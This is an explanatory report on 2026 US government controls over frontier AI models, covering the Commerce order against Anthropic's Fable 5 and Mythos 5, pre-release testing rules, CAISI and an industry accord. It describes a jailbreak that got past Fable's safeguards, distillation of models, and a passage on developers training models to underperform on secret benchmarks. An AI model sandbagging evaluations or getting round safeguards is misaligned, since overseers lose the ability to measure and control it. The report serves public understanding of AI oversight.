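The Commerce Department normally controls an export by publishing a rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by privately sending one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. The June letter was not formally a ban, since Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had the same effect until Commerce granted one or withdrew the requirement.

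According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It does not publish them, though public restrictions often follow. Unlike a regulation, which has to be public because every exporter must obey it, a letter binds only the company that receives it. Publishing a letter about a chip sale could also warn the suspected buyer to look for another supplier. That concern hardly applied to the Anthropic order, which named no buyer and covered every foreign national.

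The government needs fewer approvals to impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter than to grant the licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

The order reached users inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an American laboratory that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in California has exported it to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that computers run.

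### The two legal authorities

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for an item already subject to the regulations. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

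Section 4817 supports the use of a private letter, because it lists informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control. But it concerns technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the section's requirements for interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that Commerce's June letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

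Section 744.22 has a similar gap. It clearly allows the bureau to write to one company, but it addresses a risk tied to particular countries. Lutnick did not say in the letter which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

### Is using a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

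The strongest legal objection is that remote access to a model is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release of the model.

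Critics also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mayer Brown took this as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle doubt about an existing power and only one chamber had passed this one.

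The order's worldwide reach was harder to justify than a control on access from China would have been. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the bureau factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on those grounds. Some supporters of export controls on AI also objected. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it even stopped Canadian and British employees from doing research at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

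Outside lawyers have made most of the public arguments for the order. One is that access to a model can amount to a transfer because of distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this, and Fable's classifiers were partly meant to prevent it. The Harvard essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

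Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, suggested another argument. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, the answer may be "technology", and the user has plainly received it. This argument avoids the question of whether the model has been released. It would justify controlling dangerous answers more easily than controlling every answer. The broader control would also require the government to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models, and his letter did not mention answers.

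The best defence of the worldwide scope is that a narrower order would have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore or use a company registered in Canada, and Anthropic admitted it could not check users' nationality. This could explain an emergency order covering the general public for a few days, but not why the order also covered Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, whom the company could identify.

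Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter made the government's position look weaker because it showed that Lutnick had relied on a country-specific rule and targeted the models as a whole. A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend, but because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, that control would have affected a few employees and no ordinary users.

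### Conflicting accounts of the evidence

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with Amazon, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, 11 June. He also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

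Accounts of the next day differ. An official said the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and offered no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have argued for hours without showing any evidence. The letter came nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ended, so Anthropic evidently did not withdraw the models when asked.

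Trump adviser David Sacks gave the fullest official account in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly, and that he wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

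Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its 12 June statement. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had left this out of the first statement, and it matters because such code is closer to an attack than a description of the flaw is. Anthropic said it had tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

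| Claim | Who made it | Independent public support |
|---|---|---|
| Before its 12 June statement, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government | Anthropic | None known, though Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter |
| The flaws were minor and already known | Anthropic | None known |
| Eight other models could reproduce the exploit code | Anthropic | None known |
| Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks | An unnamed official said that talks had failed |
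| The jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon | Sacks | None known |
| The government assessed the models' risks itself | Kessler | None known, though Anthropic says that officials tested Fable's safeguards before launch |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon researchers got nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But the comparison covers only what they got. Officials may have worried that the same technique would work on harder tasks, where Fable's underlying model was much more capable than the other eight. Anthropic says the technique was too narrow for that, but outsiders cannot check this without the Amazon report or an independent test.

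### How the order ended

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said that work with Anthropic had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could now use Mythos 5 without a licence. Approving whole organisations avoided having to check each user's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 was still restricted.

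For a few days, therefore, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, but the version with more safeguards was closed to the public. This makes sense if officials were worried about who had access. The arrangement also made access to Mythos 5 depend on an official list, whereas Anthropic had previously chosen the users itself in consultation with the government.

Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, and said it blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company accepted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often.

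Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of their assessment is public. If it is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick restricted the model. They may still have considered the specific gap serious, or other officials may have disagreed with them.

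The new classifier was one of several conditions. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for and address security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. In its own post, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments continued existing work. Sacks had implied that the repair alone would be enough, but Commerce has not said whether it would have been.

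In a post on X quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required a developer to obtain approval before selling a model to the public. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence. Outsiders could not tell to what extent Anthropic itself had chosen the remaining limits on Mythos 5.

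### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The only known lawsuit against the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order affected it directly. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to suspend the order during the case.

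According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Administrative Procedure Act is the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, but Congress exempted decisions under the export control law from most of its provisions. Legion's better argument was therefore probably that the bureau had no power over remote access at all. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", whose exchange the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from sanctions. That argument mattered less because Lutnick had not relied on that act.

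Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered the question. Federal courts decide live disputes, and by July there was no order left to cancel or continuing harm to prevent. Judges can make an exception when the government could easily repeat the conduct, and Lutnick had expressly kept his options open in the 26 June letter, but Legion already had back the tools it had sued to recover.

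Anthropic was in a better position to sue, since it had received the letter and knew most about the evidence. Instead, it called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so it had good reasons to prefer a quick settlement. The government dropped or loosened the restriction before the courts had finally settled whether it was lawful, as it had with the hydrogen bomb article and Bernstein's encryption program, though this time not even a trial judge had ruled.

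### The four questions

Lutnick signed the letter, but Amazon, the White House and the Treasury were also involved. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing body. Jassy's call could have prompted the order, with the evaluation as its justification. Officials had only about a day between the call and the letter, although they may also have used results from their pre-launch tests.

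Commerce published no capability threshold beforehand and gave no test in its letter for when a jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak was enough, the government would have to stop almost every new model. This overstates the problem if officials meant to act only against jailbreaks of models as capable as Mythos 5, but they had not said so. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The government may have had a good reason to distinguish them, but without a published criterion nobody could check whether it was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

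Commerce could have published a rule. Mayer Brown suggested using the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items the department has not yet classified. Officials could have used the rule to describe the technical features that concerned them without describing any jailbreak, and every developer could have compared its own models with that description.

Anthropic was the first to disclose the order. An unnamed US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

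| Information | When the public learned it, and from whom |
|---|---|
| That the restriction existed | 12 June, from Anthropic |
| The rule behind it | Commerce has published no threshold or criterion |
| The evidence | Brief claims from Anthropic on 12 June and Sacks on 13 June, and a longer account from Anthropic on 30 June |
| The legal authority | 16 June, from the letter that Bloomberg published |
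| The dangerous detail | Anthropic described the technique only in general terms |

The government could not have kept this restriction secret for long, because millions of people would have noticed that Fable 5 had stopped working. It could have kept the reason secret if Anthropic had stayed silent. The same letter about an unreleased model would not have interrupted anyone's work, and outsiders might never have known to ask about it.

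**Who could challenge the order?** Anthropic could apply for a licence or sue, a customer did sue, and Congress could ask questions. The four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who would decide whether to restore access and on what criteria, and requested answers by 26 June. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Congress was a forum in Bovens's sense, but Kessler did not appear before it until the order had ended, and the members could not impose any immediate consequences.

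Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releases of advanced models. He pointed to a 2 June executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. When asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not.

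## Government review before release: GPT-5.6 and the unpublished US testing framework

The voluntary process that Kessler described to Congress began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, the government invited developers to let it examine their most capable models before other outsiders could use them. Officials completed a framework for these reviews by the start of August but did not publish it. By then OpenAI had limited one model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved.

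### What the order asks of developers

Because of Anthropic's Mythos model, administration officials were reportedly considering a stricter scheme in early May that would make review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump later called off a first signing of the executive order, saying he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

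The text he eventually signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a review that developers could choose to join. Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The review has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
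2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

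The 30 days in Trump's order come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November or later. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last.

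The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. The government can instead examine such a model through the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give CAISI access to unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, overlooks this work when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

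Under the order, however, the NSA's director makes the determination, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. This moved the main judgement from a civilian office that had published its assessments to an intelligence agency that rarely publishes such assessments.

### What "voluntary" means in the text

Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore skip the review, or release a covered model against the government's advice, without breaking the order.

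This protection is narrow because it covers only powers created by that section. The order's closing provisions preserve every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control law, which Lutnick relied on in his letter to Anthropic. The promise about licensing therefore did not stop him.

The closing provisions also rule out any right a company could enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days or refused to agree to a trusted partner, the developer could complain or withdraw, but it couldn't sue under the order. Trump could also change the terms by signing another order. "Voluntary" here means that the order itself contains no penalty for refusing, though a developer that refuses might face consequences outside the order.

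### GPT-5.6

In late June, while officials were still designing the testing framework, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with customers approved by the government, but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It released the model to the public on 9 July.

The arrangement resembled the trusted-partner stage in the executive order, but under the order, developers and officials are supposed to choose the partners together, for the purpose of protecting infrastructure. For GPT-5.6, the government approved customers and never published its criteria. A security company that couldn't get the model had no way to find out whether it had failed a test, missed a deadline or never been considered. OpenAI could refer the company to the government, and the government could reply that OpenAI chooses its own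 customers.

Officials have not published any test results for the model either, so outsiders can't tell why the government was content with a public release by 9 July. The results may have been reassuring, or OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards. Officials may also have only ever wanted to give defenders a short head start, in which case the results would have mattered less.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in Transformer, describes the administration as "delaying then approving" GPT-5.6 and reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. If that is right, the government's most experienced testers had little influence on the decision. "Approving" is the article's word, not an official term, but it is close to Lutnick's claim a few days earlier that he had approved Fable 5.

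OpenAI may also have a written agreement with the government. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates about executive power, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI negotiated a private deal to restrict its models to vetted partners. It makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for claims that their client believes but cannot yet prove. If the agreement exists, its terms are still secret.

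OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but it came about two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which no company in OpenAI's position could have ignored. OpenAI's public statement is some evidence that it agreed reluctantly, though a company would say much the same if it only wanted to reassure customers that the delay was temporary. OpenAI does not seem to object to government testing itself. By August it was asking policymakers to give the testing body more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

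The process was a shallow secret in Pozen's terms, because people knew that the government was restricting a named model and roughly how. They learned this from OpenAI, just as they had learned of the Anthropic order from the company involved.

### A finished framework, unpublished

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.

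OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Gold (2026) found in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials previewed the framework in August to a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations.

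| Part of the scheme | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | Published | Everyone |
| The benchmarks and the threshold | Classified | Officials, who may share assessments with developers and researchers |
| The framework | Unclassified but withheld | Officials and selected companies |
| The names of participating developers | No duty to disclose | Officials, and the public if a developer speaks |
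| The results of a review | No duty to disclose | Officials, and the developer if they share the assessment |

Trump required classification only for the benchmarking process. He did not classify the framework when he ordered it, and officials did not do so afterwards, so withholding it was a separate decision.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published their letter and led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included groups that rarely agree on regulation. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The organisations accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but they asked for the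 framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly so that Congress could use them when writing its own AI legislation.

CBS News reported the next day that the White House had not said when it might publish the framework and had not answered repeated requests for comment. Neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had volunteered that the company submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". The only public assessment of the Astra review therefore comes from the company under review. No leaked copy of the framework is known, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the order and from scattered remarks like Altman's.

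Protect Democracy tried to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It wrote to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September when none had produced any documents. Its lawyers asked the court to hurry because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, the government might have reviewed several more models under rules the public had not read.

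The suit also covers Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump requested in the same order. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check them and help distribute fixes. The White House announced it in a short press release on 14 July without naming any participating company. Congress had an interest in the details because it was deciding whether to extend legal protections that companies rely on when they share information about cyber threats. The protections were due to expire on 30 September, and legislators did not know how the clearinghouse worked.

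The closest precedent is the NSA's secret criteria for encryption exports in the early 1990s. Those criteria were at least classified, and exporters could infer something about them from a growing number of approvals and refusals. Developers in 2026 have only a few reviews to go by, and nobody has to disclose them.

### Secret tests and secret procedures

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This argument is strong for the benchmarks. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold. Even an honest developer could spoil a published test, because the questions would end up in its training data, which probably explains Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The benchmarks may also contain working exploits or reveal which kinds of attack the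 NSA most fears. Britain keeps its patent-screening keywords secret for a similar reason.

The argument has a weak point even here, since officials can share their assessments with developers, the companies best placed to train a model around the tests. But sharing an overall result with a few companies under a nondisclosure agreement is still much less risky than publishing every question.

Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. A published framework could explain how to apply, how long each stage normally takes, who selects the trusted partners and on what grounds, and what happens after a disagreement. This information would not help anyone evade a test. Protect Democracy says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and the coalition made a similar concession. The dispute is therefore mostly about a document that the government has not classified.

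Officials could also say they are withholding the procedure so that they can revise it after the first few reviews without having to defend each change, or to protect what companies told them during the drafting. They could still publish a version marked provisional, with the companies' comments and business secrets removed.

Critics also say that secrecy favours the firms that have read the framework, which Stan (2026) presents as the coalition's main complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A large developer that has seen the framework can plan its launch around a month of government access and tell customers when to expect the model. A smaller competitor does not know whether its model would qualify, whom to contact or how much staff time a review takes. Companies that commented on the draft may also have shaped it to suit the way they work.

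The order relies on releasing a model in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone else. Open-weights developers can follow this sequence before publishing a model's weights, but they can't take the model back if officials find a problem afterward. Officials may or may not have written special terms for these developers, who can't plan for either case without seeing the text.

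One reply to this complaint is that few small companies will ever build a model that qualifies if the threshold catches only the most capable ones. Another is that a company outside the scheme avoids the delay, which could be an advantage over the large firms that take part. Nobody has yet identified a small developer that lost a customer or postponed a launch because of the secrecy. The harm to competition is therefore plausible but unproven, and it depends heavily on whether a company can stay outside the scheme without consequences.

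In an August statement, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to bank regulation, arguing that outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. American bank supervisors publish their rules but generally keep examination reports on individual banks confidential, so the comparison supports a compromise more than full disclosure. Under an equivalent AI policy, the government would publish the framework but keep most test results private, which is roughly what the coalition asked for.

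### The testing body

CAISI, which might have published such rules and results, had meanwhile lost much of its public role. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and, by October 2026, had renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and in September he ordered federal agencies to use it where the law allows.

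The center has never had a permanent basis in law, and nobody in government or at an AI company is legally obliged to follow its advice. Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of what its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, receives. Transformer estimated in July that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the US has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

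It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April. He was out within four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as acting director.

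In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The public therefore lost a source of independent evidence in the same month as the executive order and the action against Anthropic, when the government began to restrict models.

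Transformer points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, and it takes this as a sign that the British testers were more effective. They probably had more people to assign, but the documents don't establish that they were more effective, because CAISI may have reported problems that neither it nor the developers made public. Readers can't check, because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

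The White House may also have limited what the British institute sees. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House asked the two companies not to give new models to the British until American officials had tested them, and that an official called this "our policy". The order can be read as supporting such a request, since it gives the government access before other trusted partners. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but if the British testers receive a model only after its release, neither government will have had it tested beforehand by anyone who publishes findings.

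In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, including a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

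Supporters of the move argue that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its independence within the Commerce Department had not given it much influence. Fall was reportedly briefed on what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do, and his staff seem to have tested them days before they went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations hardly affected the outcome. Testers who work closer to the decision-makers might have more influence. A White House official also mentioned coordination problems, which are plausible because the scheme involves the Treasury, the NSA, Homeland Security and Commerce.

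Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Appointees could also exaggerate findings against a company the administration dislikes. The removal of Burns suggests that such dislikes already influence decisions about the center. The informality makes this worse because the acting director at Commerce is responsible for the center's work on paper, so a congressional committee that asked why a finding had changed might question the wrong person.

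The move would not automatically exempt the center's records from the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's complaint treats both Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices as agencies covered by the act, unlike some other parts of the White House. The halt in publishing probably does more damage than the change in reporting lines, because an adviser close to the president can still be credible if outsiders can read the assessment and compare it with what officials did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on trust in institutions.

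### The accord

The administration took a more open approach on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted the text online, and anyone can read what the companies promised. Each agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent it from breaking into other systems;
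- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord covers more kinds of danger than the executive order, since it includes biological and chemical threats. But it is not a law and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

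Some of these promises are easy to check because the accord is public. A journalist can ask Meta or xAI which directors sit on the committee and who the external auditor is, and quote the accord if the company refuses to answer. Nobody outside the selected companies could do this with the testing framework, which was unpublished. Outsiders may not see the results of the accord's audits, however, because the auditors report to the board and the accord does not commit the companies to publishing the findings. In Bovens's terms, the forum is a committee of the company's own directors. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

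The accord also omits the framework's main subject, with no commitments from the signatories about giving the government models before release or from the government about how it would decide who may use them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked in comments to the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are setting up their own evaluators. Auditors might check a company's controls while the NSA measures what its models can do, but the administration has not explained any such division and would find it difficult to do so without describing the framework.

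### Warnings to companies that do not cooperate

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has reportedly warned that export controls could return for companies that do not cooperate with the government. Kessler had made a similar point to Congress in July. Officials from two departments have therefore linked a voluntary process to export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic.

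Michael's warning doesn't contradict the text of the executive order, because Commerce would again rely on export law. But the legal source of the penalty hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to take part. The developer could challenge a letter in court, and lawyers have offered good arguments for doing so, but it would lose sales from the first day and the case might take months.

The warning is reasonable if it means that when a developer refuses to let anyone examine a powerful model, officials have to judge the danger with less information and may choose a broad restriction because they can't justify a narrow one. In that case, cooperation protects a company by giving the government evidence that the model is safe enough. The warning is less reasonable if it means that officials would use export controls to punish a refusal, whatever the model could do.

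An outsider could tell the two apart by seeing how Commerce treated a company that declined the review and whose model was clearly below the threshold. If Commerce sent the company no letter, the controls would be a response to danger, and the review would still be voluntary for most developers. If it did send one, the review would be compulsory in practice. But the threshold is classified and companies don't have to reveal whether they took part, so the public might not recognise such a case.

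Cooperation may not offer much protection either. Anthropic had let officials test Fable's safeguards before launch but still received the letter. Commerce lifted the controls after the company promised closer cooperation. Other developers could reasonably conclude that joining the review is safer but does not guarantee protection.

The administration could make its description of the reviews as "voluntary" more credible by publishing any part of the framework that covers refusal. It could state that declining a review will not by itself lead to export controls without revealing anything about the tests. A company that received a letter could then cite that commitment, although it could not enforce it in court.

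## Encryption weaknesses found by unreleased models, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, in separate tests by their researchers, unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or give a date for publishing the details.

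### Post-quantum encryption

Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes in RSA. Quantum computers can do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and the NSA (2022) warned that a large enough one could break the public-key systems in use. Nobody is known to have built one that large. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. NIST published US standards for it in 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a shared key, and another, ML-DSA, creates and checks digital signatures.

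Organisations have a reason to switch to post-quantum encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break current encryption. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and store them to read later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a June 2026 memo gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. Other systems have until 2035.

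### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattice problems. In one paper, Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that solves some of these problems "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, meaning that its running time grows more slowly as keys get longer. It overtakes the older methods only at key sizes far beyond those in use. At real sizes it is much slower, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

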